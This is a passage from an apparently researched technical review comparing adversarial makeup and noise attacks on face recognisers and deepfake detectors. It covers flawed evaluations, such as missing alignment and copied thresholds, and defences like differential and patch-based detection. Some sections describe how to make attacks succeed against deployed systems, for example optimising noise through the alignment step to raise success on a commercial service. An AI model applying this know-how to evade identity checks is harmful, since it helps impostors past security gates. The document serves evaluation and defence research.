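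| RMT-GAN paper, LADN | 3.0% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 31.5% | 41.6% | 15.8% | 60.8% | – |
| RMT-GAN paper, CelebA-HQ | 6.2% | 19.2% | 29.4% | 29.8% | 53.2% | 12.5% | 44.9% | – |
| Flux-Guard paper, LADN | 2.8% | – | 26.0% | – | 41.5% | – | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| Flux-Guard paper, CelebA-HQ | 10.4% | – | 25.7% | – | 53.1% | – | 44.8% | 75.9% |

Yin and colleagues, who developed Adv-Makeup, allowed every noise attack to change only the area around the eyes, where their method adds eye shadow. Eye shadow from a trained generator transferred better than noise in the same area, but this doesn't show that it beats noise over the whole image. In the RMT-GAN paper, where the noise apparently had no such restriction, Adv-Makeup did worse than FGSM and PGD on CelebA-HQ and worse than MI-FGSM on both datasets. Lyu and colleagues found Adv-Makeup stronger on average, but FGSM and MI-FGSM both beat it on IR152.

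Makeup over the whole face has done better. AMT-GAN beat FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM on average in every test in the table that included them. DiffAM beat PGD by 44 points on LADN and 50 on CelebA-HQ. But TIP-IM beat AMT-GAN by about eight points on CelebA-HQ in two of the papers. With fixed targets, RMT-GAN also scored lower than TIP-IM on CelebA-HQ, at 41.6% compared with 53.2%.

Lyu and colleagues repeated their test at a false-accept rate of 0.1%. On CelebA-HQ, AMT-GAN's average success rate fell to 23.9% and MI-FGSM's to 10.7%, so makeup still succeeded more often than MI-FGSM at the stricter threshold but failed on most photographs. Their own method, 3DAM-GAN, averaged 36.1%.

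### How much the noise baselines can bear

The table contains fewer independent experiments than it seems to. The AMT-GAN and TIP-IM results for individual recognisers are almost identical in Liu and colleagues' RMT-GAN paper and Wang and colleagues' Flux-Guard paper, so these papers probably reuse the same measurements. Where figures differ between papers, the gaps are large. PGD averages 7.7% on LADN in the RMT-GAN paper and 26.0% in the Flux-Guard paper. TIP-IM averages 9.2% on CelebA-HQ in Lyu and colleagues' test and about 53% in the other two papers. Lyu and colleagues chose different target people, which may explain some of the TIP-IM gap.

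The noise budget could also explain these differences, but none of the four papers states it. The omission is serious because changing the budget alone took MI-FGSM from almost complete failure to almost complete success in dodging tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues. Without the budget, a reader can't tell whether makeup beat strong noise or noise the researchers had set too low.

Makeup has no comparable limit. Liu and colleagues measured an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20.2 decibels for AMT-GAN's images on CelebA-HQ. FGSM noise would produce the same figure at about 25 levels, roughly three times the 8 levels that Tong and colleagues allowed PGD. At 26 levels, MI-FGSM succeeded on 93.2% of whole photographs in the dodging tests. That rate is not directly comparable with AMT-GAN's, because dodging is usually easier than impersonation. But it suggests that noise with the same pixel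 error as makeup would be much harder to outperform, though it would probably also look worse.

FGSM and PGD are weak baselines for a transfer test because neither guards against overfitting to the surrogate models, whereas AMT-GAN's training does. TI-DIM, a momentum attack with added random resizing and tolerance of small shifts, is a fairer baseline. AMT-GAN still beat it on both datasets in the RMT-GAN paper. TI-DIM averaged 43.1% on CelebA-HQ, only two points below AMT-GAN, but trailed by 20 points on LADN.

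The comparison also depends on the attack's goal. Lyu and colleagues tested how often each method prevented a match with another photograph of the same person. On CelebA-HQ, unedited photographs failed to match 7.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% after MI-FGSM, 40.2% after AMT-GAN and 67.1% after 3DAM-GAN. However, they apparently optimised the MI-FGSM noise to make the face resemble a target person rather than to prevent a match with the original. MI-FGSM prevents far more matches when optimised for that purpose, so this result is weak evidence that makeup works better.

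Makeup methods are faster once the generator is trained. Lyu and colleagues measured 0.14 seconds per image for AMT-GAN, 0.22 for FGSM and about 2 for ten-step PGD.

### What people notice

A pixel budget would be a reasonable measure of visibility if people noticed larger changes more often, whatever the attack. Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, tested this with four noise attacks that repeatedly query a recogniser. Online workers judged whether altered and unaltered faces had been edited. Eleven people judged each image, and the majority decided the answer.

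Larger budgets generally made the noise easier to notice, but the size of the change did not reliably predict its visibility. The NES attack's changes had an average Euclidean length of 9.1, and the majority judged about 82% of the images correctly. The Square attack's changes were larger, averaging 10.0, yet the majority was right on only 60%. Structural dissimilarity predicted visibility little better. In one pair of settings, the Bandits and Square attacks both averaged 0.033 on this measure, but the majority was right on about 54% of the images for Bandits and 71% for Square. Each rate is based on only about 100 images, so small differences between them mean little.

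Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues did not test FGSM, PGD or makeup. But if pixel measures are unreliable even for comparing different kinds of noise, they are a poor way to match noise with makeup.

A small study of makeup also found that better pixel scores did not mean better ratings from people. Liu and colleagues asked 25 people to give scores out of 100 to images from three makeup methods, based on naturalness, quality and makeup transfer. Adv-Makeup had by far the best pixel scores because it changes so little of the face, with a structural similarity above 0.99, but it received the lowest average rating, 55, compared with 63 for AMT-GAN and 83 for RMT-GAN. Its low rating may partly reflect how little makeup it transfers, since the participants were rating that too. The study included no noise attacks, so it does not show whether people would prefer makeup to PGD.

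### After the image leaves the attacker

Image processing tends to weaken makeup attacks less than FGSM and PGD attacks. In tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, the half-pixel shift in sampling lowered MI-FGSM's success by as much as 55.5 points, but AMT-GAN's by only 2.0 and DiffAM's by 1.2. The makeup attacks were less successful to begin with and aimed at impersonation rather than dodging, but the difference fits the idea that broad colour survives resampling better than fine noise.

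Printing is a harsher test. Lyu and colleagues printed edited photographs, photographed the prints and compared the new photographs with other pictures of the same people. The table gives the average similarity on each recogniser and the recogniser's threshold. A dodging attack succeeds when the similarity falls below the threshold.

| Photograph | IRSE50 | IR152 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
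| Threshold | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.409 | 0.302 |
| Unedited | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| TI-DIM | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| TIP-IM | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| AMT-GAN | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 3DAM-GAN | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Neither kind of noise brought the average below any recogniser's threshold, but AMT-GAN did so for two recognisers and 3DAM-GAN for three. The test used only five pairs of photographs, and the noise may again have been optimised for the wrong goal. A print also reproduces digital makeup far more exactly than a brush would.

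### No direct test on deepfake detectors

Searches found no study that tested landmark makeup and either FGSM or PGD on the same deepfake detector. *Imperceptible Face Forgery Attack via Adversarial Semantic Mask* (2024) is the closest they found. It limits calculated changes to particular regions of the face to deceive forgery detectors, but the changes are not makeup.

Comparing separate studies is not a reliable way to tell whether makeup is stronger than PGD, because the detectors, fakes and training data differed. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, MesoInception-4 caught 5% of fakes with drawn makeup. In the trace-removal study by Liu and colleagues, five other detectors caught 24% on average after transferred PGD. These figures make makeup seem stronger, especially as the drawing program used no detector. But MesoInception-4 missed a quarter of the fakes even before the makeup,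 and the other five detectors together missed only about a tenth before PGD. Training data alone can make a bigger difference than the gap between the two studies, as TwoStreamNet's results after training on the small and large sets showed.

The changes were not matched for visibility either. The PGD images probably contained noise of about 8 levels, but the Monash researchers did not report how much their makeup changed the pixel values.

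A direct test could use the published MesoInception-4 and one set of fakes. It would compare drawn makeup with PGD calculated on that detector, PGD calculated on a different detector, and PGD restricted to the areas the makeup covers. People would rate how natural the images looked, and every image would go through the same compression before the detector classified it. PGD calculated on MesoInception-4 itself would very probably match or beat the makeup, given how completely PGD has defeated other detectors when it had full access to them. The result for PGD calculated on a different detector is much harder to predict.

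## Whether the reported success rates hold in a deployed pipeline

A published success rate predicts how an attack would perform in practice only if the test prepares images as a real system would. In November 2026, Parlayıcı and colleagues checked thirteen attack methods published since 2021, including the makeup methods Adv-Makeup, AMT-GAN, CLIP2Protect and DiffAM. They read the evaluation code for ten, the attack code for two and only the paper for one. Most of the tests skipped alignment and used thresholds that did not suit the recogniser's input images.

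### Whole photographs instead of aligned faces

Deployed recognisers align and crop the face, but seven of the thirteen methods shrink the whole photograph to the recogniser's input size. Adv-Makeup is a partial exception among the seven, because its photographs came from an already aligned collection. Four other methods crop to a face detector's box without aligning the face inside it, and one paper does not document this step. Only TIP-IM, a noise method from 2021, aligns the face during its evaluation.

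CLIP2Protect's code measures success on the cropped face but saves the uncropped picture, so the file a user would post is not the image that was scored.

Parlayıcı and colleagues took photographs that already contained MI-FGSM noise and scored each one both whole and as an aligned crop, with a separate threshold for each method. Dodging succeeded on 54.8% of the whole photographs but only 24.4% of the aligned crops. On three newer recognisers that were not used to build the noise, average success fell from 40.9% to 1.9%.

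The success rate on Face++, a commercial service, was close to the rate with aligned crops. On 99 photographs, MI-FGSM succeeded 72.0% of the time in the laboratory test with whole photographs, 13.0% with aligned crops and 13.1% on Face++.

These tests compared each attacked photograph with its own unedited original, which a real operator might not have. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using one to nine other photographs of each of 142 people, counting an attack as successful only if the attacked photograph matched none of that person's others. Alignment still lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by 27.5 percentage points.

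### How resampling destroys fine noise

Parlayıcı and colleagues added the parts of alignment one at a time. Cropping lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by 4.7 points, rotation by 1.5, and the change in resampling by 26.6.

Resampling means calculating the pixels of a new image from those of an old one. To shrink a photograph from 256 pixels wide to 112, software samples it about every 2.29 pixels. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, gives each new pixel a weighted average of the old pixels on either side of its sampling position. The table shows the weights along the start of one row, first at the original sampling positions and then with every position moved by half a new pixel.

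| New pixel | Original grid | Shifted grid |
|---|---|---|
| First | 36% of pixel 1, 64% of pixel 2 | 21% of pixel 2, 79% of pixel 3 |
| Second | 7% of pixel 3, 93% of pixel 4 | 93% of pixel 5, 7% of pixel 6 |
| Third | 79% of pixel 6, 21% of pixel 7 | 64% of pixel 7, 36% of pixel 8 |

Suppose an attack darkens pixels 1 and 2 by 16 levels and brightens pixels 3 and 4 by 16. On the original grid, the first new pixel becomes 16 levels darker and the second 16 levels brighter, as intended. On the shifted grid, the first new pixel becomes about 9 levels brighter instead of darker.

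On the shifted grid, the second new pixel loses nearly all of its noise because it takes 93% of its value from pixel 5. No new pixel uses pixel 5 on the original grid, so a surrogate with that grid has a zero gradient there and doesn't lead the attack to change it. If pixel 5 is unchanged, at most about one level of noise remains in the second new pixel.

Broad colour behaves differently. If lipstick darkens all eight pixels by 16 levels, every new pixel becomes 16 levels darker on either grid.

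Software can avoid skipping pixels by blurring an image before shrinking it, a step called antialiasing. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found that the resizing functions in the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow omit this blur by default. Several of the thirteen methods use the PyTorch function. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) shows how far an attacker can exploit the skipped pixels. In one example, a picture showed a sloth at intermediate sizes but a shark at the size a classifier would receive. With antialiasing, the small version showed the sloth again.

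Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the effect of the grid alone by moving the sampling positions by half a new pixel without changing the scale or crop. The table gives MI-FGSM's dodging success on each recogniser.

| Recogniser | Original grid | Shifted grid |
|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 66.0% | 10.5% |
| IRSE50 | 47.5% | 3.0% |
| MobileFace | 57.5% | 5.5% |
| FaceNet | 47.5% | 36.5% |

FaceNet takes images 160 pixels wide, while the other three recognisers take images 112 pixels wide. Noise built on those three had never matched FaceNet's pixel grid, so moving the grid weakened it less. When the researchers made FaceNet use the 112-pixel grid in the whole-photograph test, the drop caused by alignment grew from 9.5 to 28.5 points. Some of the apparent transfer between recognisers in published tests may therefore come from a shared pixel grid.

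### How well makeup survives the same shift

The lipstick example suggests why the same shift lowered AMT-GAN's success rate by only 2.0 points and DiffAM's by 1.2. Both attempted impersonation and started with lower success rates than MI-FGSM, but they also lost a smaller share of their success. AMT-GAN lost about a seventh of its 14.1% success rate at a corrected threshold, whereas MI-FGSM lost more than four fifths of its success rate on IR152.

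Smooth noise concentrated on the face also held up well. The success rate of the researchers' own attack of this kind fell only from 92.9% to 86.0% on aligned crops.

### Thresholds copied from older code

Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four thresholds, one for each standard recogniser. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced these thresholds to Adv-Makeup's code from July 2021. The thresholds appeared in AMT-GAN's code in April 2022, and six later programs contain the same values to six decimal places. None of the papers explains how they were calculated.

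The thresholds are supposed to give a false-accept rate of 1%. The researchers checked this with the 500 portraits they had used to calibrate their own thresholds.

| Recogniser | Copied threshold | Correct for aligned crops | Correct for whole photographs | False accepts at copied threshold, aligned | False accepts at copied threshold, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
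| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.8% | 5.4% |

The copied thresholds are roughly right for aligned crops but too low for whole photographs. A recogniser gives two strangers a higher similarity score when the images also include their backgrounds and are framed similarly, so the threshold has to be higher to avoid matching them.

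These portraits had no identity labels, so two of them could have shown the same person. The researchers therefore repeated the check with photographs of 500 different celebrities. The copied thresholds accepted 1.5% to 8.9% of strangers on whole photographs, compared with 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops.

The same problem may affect the makeup papers. In Hu and colleagues' results, MobileFace matched 12.7% of unedited celebrity photographs to the target person, when it should have matched about 1%. MobileFace also had the highest rate in both checks on whole photographs. However, the paper used only four target identities, so one target who resembles many people could account for much of the excess.

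### Why the error helps impersonation and hurts dodging

Suppose a test uses a similarity threshold of 0.30 when the correct one is 0.40. If an attacked photograph has a similarity of 0.35 to a stored photograph of the same person, the result is a match and the dodging attack is counted as a failure, although it would succeed at the correct threshold. If another photograph has a similarity of 0.35 to an impersonation target, the attack is counted as a success, although it would fail at the correct threshold.

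A threshold that is too low understates the success rate of dodging attacks and overstates that of impersonation attacks. Nearly all the makeup papers report impersonation, so this error makes their methods look stronger.

Parlayıcı and colleagues reran AMT-GAN and DiffAM and scored the images with both the copied thresholds and the correct ones. The table gives the average impersonation success rate on the four recognisers. The DiffAM rates on aligned crops are derived from the reported differences between the two inputs.

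| Method | Threshold | Whole photographs | Aligned crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMT-GAN | Copied | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| AMT-GAN | Corrected | 14.1% | 12.8% |
| DiffAM | Copied | 31.6% | 25.9% |
| DiffAM | Corrected | 14.7% | 22.8% |

On whole photographs, correcting the threshold more than halved both methods' success rates. Alignment then changed AMT-GAN's rate by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. It raised DiffAM's rate by 8.1 points, but almost all of that increase came from MobileFace, the recogniser whose two correct thresholds are furthest apart.

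The aligned rates at corrected thresholds are the closest to what a deployed system would produce. At those rates, AMT-GAN would probably succeed about one time in eight and DiffAM a little more than one time in five. Many real systems use a stricter false-accept rate than 1%, which would lower both figures.

Neither rerun tested dodging, so the rates in the table do not measure how often either makeup method would stop a deployed system from recognising the person photographed. An attacker can pursue dodging and impersonation at once, and *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) proposes a way to strengthen dodging while preserving impersonation.

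### Measuring the change without a threshold

An attack can also weaken without its success rate changing. For example, a dodging attack that lowers the similarity score to 0.10 on whole photographs and 0.20 on aligned crops succeeds on both at a threshold of 0.30, even though it is weaker on the crops. The success rate changes most when many photographs have scores close to the threshold.

Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also compare the similarities directly:

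Δcos = cos_whole − cos_aligned

Each cosine measures the similarity between the attacked photograph and its unedited original after both are prepared the same way. In the example, Δcos is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. A negative value means the attacked photograph is more similar to the original after the system's alignment step, so the whole-photograph test made the attack seem stronger than it is.

The formula comes from the attack's margin, which is how far the similarity lies below the threshold τ:

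m = τ − cos

Moving from whole photographs to aligned crops changes the margin by

Δm = (τ_aligned − τ_whole) − (cos_aligned − cos_whole)

An unedited photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself with either input, so its margin changes by τ_aligned − τ_whole, independent of the attack. Subtracting this change removes both thresholds and leaves Δcos.

Δcos is much steadier than the success rate. As the noise budget rose from 8 to 32 levels, the number of percentage points by which alignment lowered MI-FGSM's success rate varied by a factor of 8.2, with the largest drop at 16 levels. Δcos stayed between −0.028 and −0.037, a factor of only 1.34. In the larger test on 1,000 portraits, Δcos averaged −0.109 on the four standard recognisers and −0.239 on the three newer ones.

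The finding that alignment weakens MI-FGSM therefore doesn't depend on the researchers' thresholds. MobileFace is an exception, because its Δcos had the opposite sign to the other standard recognisers' in five of six comparisons. An operator also can't use Δcos alone to work out how many people a system would miss, because that number depends on the threshold.

The researchers report Δcos only for dodging. Impersonation would need an extra correction, because an unedited photograph's similarity to the target is not 1 and can change with alignment.

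### The unexplained gap in DiffAM's results

Sun and colleagues reported an average success rate of 75.79% for DiffAM on celebrity photographs. Parlayıcı and colleagues reran it with the released code and the same copied thresholds but got 31.6%, so the thresholds cannot be the reason for the lower rate.

Their scoring is unlikely to be the cause, since DiffAM's own evaluation code gave 30.8% on the same images. They kept the released settings and changed the program only so that it would run on current software and a smaller graphics processor. The difference must therefore come mainly from how each group made the images or which photographs and targets it used.

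Sun and colleagues averaged their results over five reference makeups, but the released program uses one by default. Running all five against one target raised the average success rate from 33.8% to 40.0%, which closed only 15% of the gap with the reported rate. The original test also divided 1,000 photographs among four targets, while the rerun tried the same 100 photographs against every target. This difference may explain some of the remaining gap of 36 percentage points, but nobody has shown that it does.

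The rerun also casts doubt on the claim that the makeup style hardly matters. The three reference makeups that appear in both papers had average success rates of 76% to 78% in the original and 34% to 41% in the rerun. Across all five makeups, success on IRSE50 ranged from 49% to 81%. The choice of target mattered even more. With one makeup, success on IRSE50 ranged from 2% to 64% depending on the target.

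The gap between reported and rerun success rates is smaller for AMT-GAN. Hu and colleagues reported rates averaging 44.9% on celebrity photographs, while the rerun, which used 149 images instead of 1,000, averaged 30.2%. A 2025 paper on a portrait generator called Adv-CPG reports an average of 29.6% for AMT-GAN on the same collection at the same nominal thresholds.

These gaps weaken the case that makeup attacks succeed more often than noise attacks. When rerun at copied thresholds, DiffAM succeeded 31.6% of the time, barely above the 29.8% that Sun and colleagues list for the noise attack MI-FGSM. A fair comparison would also require rerunning MI-FGSM, since its published rate comes from the same kind of test as DiffAM's. Parlayıcı and colleagues did not rerun Adv-Makeup, CLIP2Protect or any other makeup method, so their results don't show whether large gaps are common.

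### Changing the face detector

Besides alignment, an attacker may not know which face detector or resizing method a pipeline uses. Croft and colleagues tested seven detectors and four resizing methods on 3,000 celebrity photographs. They found that changing the detector could cut a noise attack's success rate by 78 percentage points, even when the attacker had full access to the recogniser.

The largest drop in success rate came from LowKey, a noise attack that penalises visible changes, when the attacker used the Centerface detector and the system used OpenCV's. These detectors can crop the same face very differently. YOLOv8 and RetinaFace produce similar crops, and noise made with either one worked almost perfectly against a system using the other.

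The resizing method mattered much less. This is compatible with the half-pixel result, because moving or rescaling the sampling positions damages fine noise, and different interpolation formulas can still sample the same positions.

Noise can also disturb the detector. When Croft and colleagues ran the same detector again on the attacked photographs, the new face boxes overlapped the old ones by about 93%. That small shift raised the average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30 for LowKey and from −0.16 to 0.00 for the momentum attack. All of these values are low enough to evade most systems, but an attack whose similarity scores were closer to the match threshold might fail.

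Parlayıcı and colleagues found the reverse. Their noise displaced the detected landmarks by 2.56 pixels on average, and the poorer alignment slightly helped the attack. They attribute the difference to where each group optimised its noise. Noise fitted to a particular crop works less well when the crop moves, whereas noise fitted to the whole photograph was never matched to a crop.

The large losses between detectors may not occur in systems that align faces. Croft and colleagues used photographs that were already aligned and left the alignment step out of their study. With five-landmark alignment, Parlayıcı and colleagues measured almost the same success rates with two detectors, 24.4% and 25.2% for MI-FGSM and 12.8% and 13.3% for AMT-GAN. Alignment moves the face to the same template whichever detector finds it, so the shape of the detector's box hardly matters.

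### Noise that allows for alignment

An attacker who expects the system to align faces can include alignment in the optimisation. At each iteration, the program aligns the attacked photograph as a deployed system would, computes the embedding, and backpropagates the gradient through the alignment to the original pixels. LowKey did this in 2021, but most later methods left it out.

Parlayıcı and colleagues added the procedure to MI-FGSM. They moved the landmarks slightly at random, because different detectors place them differently, and used the whole photograph in about half of the steps so that the noise would work with either input. Dodging success rose from 24.4% to 74.6% on aligned crops with the same budget of 16 levels, and from 13.1% to 56.6% on Face++.

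Croft and colleagues used a similar remedy, optimising the noise over five face crops and four kinds of resizing at once. This raised LowKey's success rate from 66% to 90% against a system using OpenCV's detector.

The noise is therefore weak on aligned crops because it was optimised for the wrong input, and an attacker can remove most of that weakness. A makeup method that outperforms plain MI-FGSM on aligned crops has only been shown to outperform a baseline that does not account for alignment.

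Several makeup papers use TIP-IM as a baseline, and testing without alignment may have lowered its scores. The original version of TIP-IM optimises noise on the aligned face. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured its dodging success at 42.9% on aligned crops and 17.8% on whole photographs, so testing without alignment reduced its measured success by more than half. The makeup papers tested impersonation rather than dodging, and may have run TIP-IM differently, so it is unknown how much their comparisons understate its success, if at all.

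Makeup attacks might benefit from the same procedure, but Parlayıcı and colleagues applied it only to noise. The gain would probably be smaller, since alignment barely weakened AMT-GAN and DiffAM once the thresholds were correct.

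## Detecting makeup attacks and making classifiers robust to them

An operator can check each image for signs of a makeup attack, or train a classifier to give the right answer despite the makeup. Several detectors catch most of the makeup attacks in research datasets, but some would also flag many people who wear makeup innocently. Researchers have mostly tested robust training against noise and ordinary image edits, not makeup.

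### Comparing the face with the claimed identity

A passport gate has two images to work with: the photograph its camera has just taken and the trusted one in the passport. The differential detector that Rathgeb and colleagues proposed uses both. A face recogniser computes an embedding from each image, and the detector subtracts one from the other:

d = f(camera) − f(reference)

The result is a list of 512 differences. A support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary between two groups of points, then classifies the list as a genuine attempt or an attack. Two photographs of the same person also differ with age, lighting and expression, so the SVM has to learn which differences suggest an impostor.

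There were too few real makeup attacks to train on, so the researchers generated 3,290 artificial ones. For each one, they paired a photograph of a person without makeup with one of a celebrity in heavy makeup. Software warped the first face until its landmarks matched the celebrity's, to imitate how contouring changes a face's apparent shape. A makeup-transfer network then copied the celebrity's makeup onto the warped face. Varying the strength of the warp, to represent attackers of different skill, did not improve detection.

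The researchers tested the detector on the celebrity imitations in MIFS. Some of the genuine pairs showed the same woman with makeup in one or both images, so the test included women who wore makeup without impersonating anyone. The table compares the detector with simpler alternatives.

| What the detector uses | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| ArcFace embeddings of both images | 0.7% |
| FaceNet embeddings of both images | 3.3% |
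| Landmark positions in both images | 16.4% |
| Estimated depth in both images | 21.9% |
| Texture in both images | 33.8% |
| ArcFace embedding of the camera image only | 38.8% |

Without the reference image, ArcFace's embedding was not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. This supports the researchers' view that makeup alone does not reveal an attack.

The 0.7% is less impressive than it looks because most of the imitations were poor, and a simple similarity threshold might have done about as well. On the commercial recogniser in the same study, one threshold rejected 0.08% of genuine pairs and accepted 2.1% of attacks, while a stricter one rejected 6.3% of genuine pairs and accepted no attacks. Somewhere between those thresholds, the two error rates must be equal, at a value between 0.08% and 2.1%. This comparison is rough because the recogniser and the genuine pairs were different,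 but the study did not include a simple similarity threshold among its alternatives.

A more useful measure would be how many attacks the detector catches among those that fool the recogniser. In MIFS, 27 of the 428 attempts matched their target at a false-accept rate of 0.1%. An error rate of 0.7% corresponds to three missed attacks out of 428. If all three were among the 27 that matched, the detector would miss 11% of the successful attacks.

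Attacks by skilled makeup artists would probably be harder to detect. Their imitations had an average similarity to the target of 0.60 on a commercial recogniser, compared with 0.17 for the imitations in the MIFS dataset. Drozdowski and colleagues, who collected the skilled attacks, did not test a detector on them.

### Judging a single image

Differential detection needs a claimed identity, and a person hiding from a watchlist does not supply one. The detector must then rely on the camera image alone.

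Kotwal and colleagues built a detector of this kind for the old-age makeup in AIM. It uses features from several layers of a neural network, some describing texture and others shape. It classified 93% of the recordings correctly, and combining the texture and shape scores could improve accuracy.

The genuine recordings in AIM show people without makeup, so the 93% measures how well the detector separates faces with makeup from faces without it. The detector also did well on collections of everyday makeup, so Rathgeb and colleagues suggest it may detect makeup in general. Such a detector is still useful if the recogniser then processes faces with makeup using different settings, but a gate that treated every detection as an attack would stop many honest travellers.

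Training data can also cause the opposite error. CelebA-Spoof is a large collection for training detectors of printed photographs, masks and similar attacks. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, found that everyone labelled as wearing makeup in it is genuine, so a detector trained on it could learn to treat makeup as a sign of a genuine user. They added makeup labels to six other collections, but those contain no makeup attacks, only prints, replayed videos, masks and wax figures.

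General-purpose detectors can also miss makeup when they extract features from the whole face. *On the Generalisation Capabilities of Fisher Vector based Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2021) lists makeup among the attacks that such a detector accepted as genuine, and the researchers suggest that analysing separate regions might help.

### Looking at seven regions of the face

The detector in *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework*, from April 2026, does analyse regions separately. It works in two stages:

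1. A network examines the whole face. A technique called Grad-CAM uses the network's gradients to produce a heatmap of the areas that most influenced its decision. The software averages the top half of the heatmap values in each of seven regions to give that region an attention score.
2. Seven smaller networks examine one region each. The software multiplies each network's output by the region's attention score, and a final classifier combines the results.

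Someone may have changed only their nose, or only their cheeks and forehead. The attention scores let the final classifier give more weight to the regions that look altered. On one split of the data, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 10.4% for the whole-face network, 10.0% for the regions without attention scores and 7.8% for the full system.

The researchers collected 853 images of 635 disguised people and one image each of 719 undisguised people. The disguises include latex and silicone as well as cosmetics. In five rounds of testing, each on people who were not in the training data, the detector missed 6.8% of disguises and flagged 11.1% of undisguised faces, an average error of 8.97%. On SiW-Mv2, an existing collection of spoofing videos, the average error was 1.34% for cosmetics and zero for two other kinds of makeup attack.

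The gap suggests that the makeup in SiW-Mv2 is easier to detect. The researchers describe the makeup in existing collections as often exaggerated, and they kept only realistic disguises in their own. Their images also vary more in quality, and many of the errors came from blur, poor light and compression. How the data was split is unlikely to explain the gap, because both tests used the same kinds of attack for training and testing, but different people.

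The SiW-Mv2 result probably depends on very few videos. With false alarms held at 1%, the detector caught 91.66% of the cosmetics attacks, which fits 11 out of 12 or 22 out of 24. At either size, one more or fewer detection would change the rate by at least four percentage points.

Even the 8.97% may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the design using images from the same collection, and some of the genuine faces came from sources such as CelebA that supplied no disguises. The detector could have learned to recognise a source's typical lighting or compression instead of the disguises, although the training included steps to discourage this. A stronger test would train the detector on one collection and test it on the other.

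Heavy disguise can also disrupt the step that locates the regions. The landmark program dlib, which the Monash researchers used to draw makeup, failed on 78 of the 853 disguised images but only 7 of the 719 genuine ones. A newer program, SPIGA, found the landmarks in all of them.

### Training on altered faces

A developer can also try to make the recogniser ignore makeup. *A Survey on Face Data Augmentation* (2019) describes using makeup transfer to produce training images of the same person in many makeup styles. These images all keep the same identity label, so training pushes the network to give them similar embeddings.

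This approach works better for everyday makeup than for optimised attacks. An attacker picks a design because the recogniser performs poorly on it, and a random set of styles may include nothing similar. In the 2021 corridor experiment, random makeup reduced recognition far less than optimised makeup did.

Concas and colleagues suggest training deepfake and morph detectors on filtered faces, or combining a detector for filtered images with one for unfiltered images. They did not test either idea. The training set would need makeup or filters on both real and fake faces, because if only the fakes had them, the detector would learn to treat them as evidence of a fake.

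Adversarial training goes further by repeatedly attacking the current version of the model and training it on the results. In Liu and colleagues' trace-removal study, it helped detectors catch more fakes altered with PGD, an attack that adds noise rather than makeup. Applying it to makeup would require optimising new designs against the model throughout training. The paper on the patch-based detector leaves adversarial training to future work, and a search found no published test of it on makeup.

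In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) warn that adversarial training and image preprocessing often fail against attacks that are new or adapted to the defence. Entrants in their competition had to detect attacked faces or recognise people despite the attack. The hidden test included gradient noise, corrupted pixel values and a grid of black lines across the face, but no makeup.

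### Attack-aware deepfake detection

In *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations*, Fatima, Khan and Behzad (2025) trained a detector on six kinds of edits that can hide signs of manipulation: recompression, slight warping, removing noise and adding artificial grain, smoothing the borders of the face, small changes in colour and brightness, and the kind of re-encoding that social media apps perform.

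For each training image x with label y, the program picks three of the edits at random and trains on the one that gives the highest loss:

t* = argmax_(t ∈ K) loss( f(t(x)), y )

Here K is the set of three edits and f is the detector. Suppose the image is fake and the detector gives it a 95% chance of being fake after recompression, 80% after warping and 60% after regraining. The losses are 0.05, 0.22 and 0.51, so the program trains on the regrained version. When the finished detector checks an image, it averages its scores over three slightly altered copies.

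The test used 118 real and 122 fake images, each with and without the edits. Accuracy was 100% on the unedited images and at least 99.17% (238 of 240) after each edit. The detector ranked every fake above every real image in all conditions.

These results do not show how much the special training helped, because Fatima and colleagues give no matching figures for a detector trained without it. They credit the training and test-time averaging with raising accuracy on regrained images from 94.17%, but that figure is the same detector's accuracy at a different decision threshold. The test used the same six edits as the training. None of them was makeup, but a developer could add drawn lipstick or eyeshadow as a seventh.

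### Removing the attack before matching

Purification tries to restore the original image before the recogniser sees it. *FaceGuard* (2020) trains a network P to estimate the adversarial change, then subtracts it:

x_pur = x_adv − P(x_adv)

Training keeps the purifier's corrections small so that it does not alter the face. This suits attacks that use faint noise, but lipstick may change a pixel by 50 levels or more, so the purifier would leave most of the lipstick in place.

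*Anti-Makeup* (2017) uses a generative network to turn a made-up face into a bare one before matching. One part of the training makes the result look like a real photograph, while another preserves the features that identify the person. The method improved matching between photographs with and without makeup. This is direct evidence about ordinary makeup, but not about makeup optimised to fool a recogniser.

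An attack might also disrupt the network that removes the makeup. Hu and colleagues had this problem with AMT-GAN, whose adversarial changes interfered with its own restoration of the bare face. Diffusion models have since made makeup removal more realistic, but Sun and colleagues used it in DiffAM to prepare an attack and did not test it as a defence.

### The cost of false alarms

Attackers are probably rare at most checkpoints, so even a fairly accurate detector may flag far more honest people than attackers. Suppose that of 100,000 travellers passing through a gate, ten wear makeup to impersonate someone and another 30,000 wear noticeable makeup for ordinary reasons.

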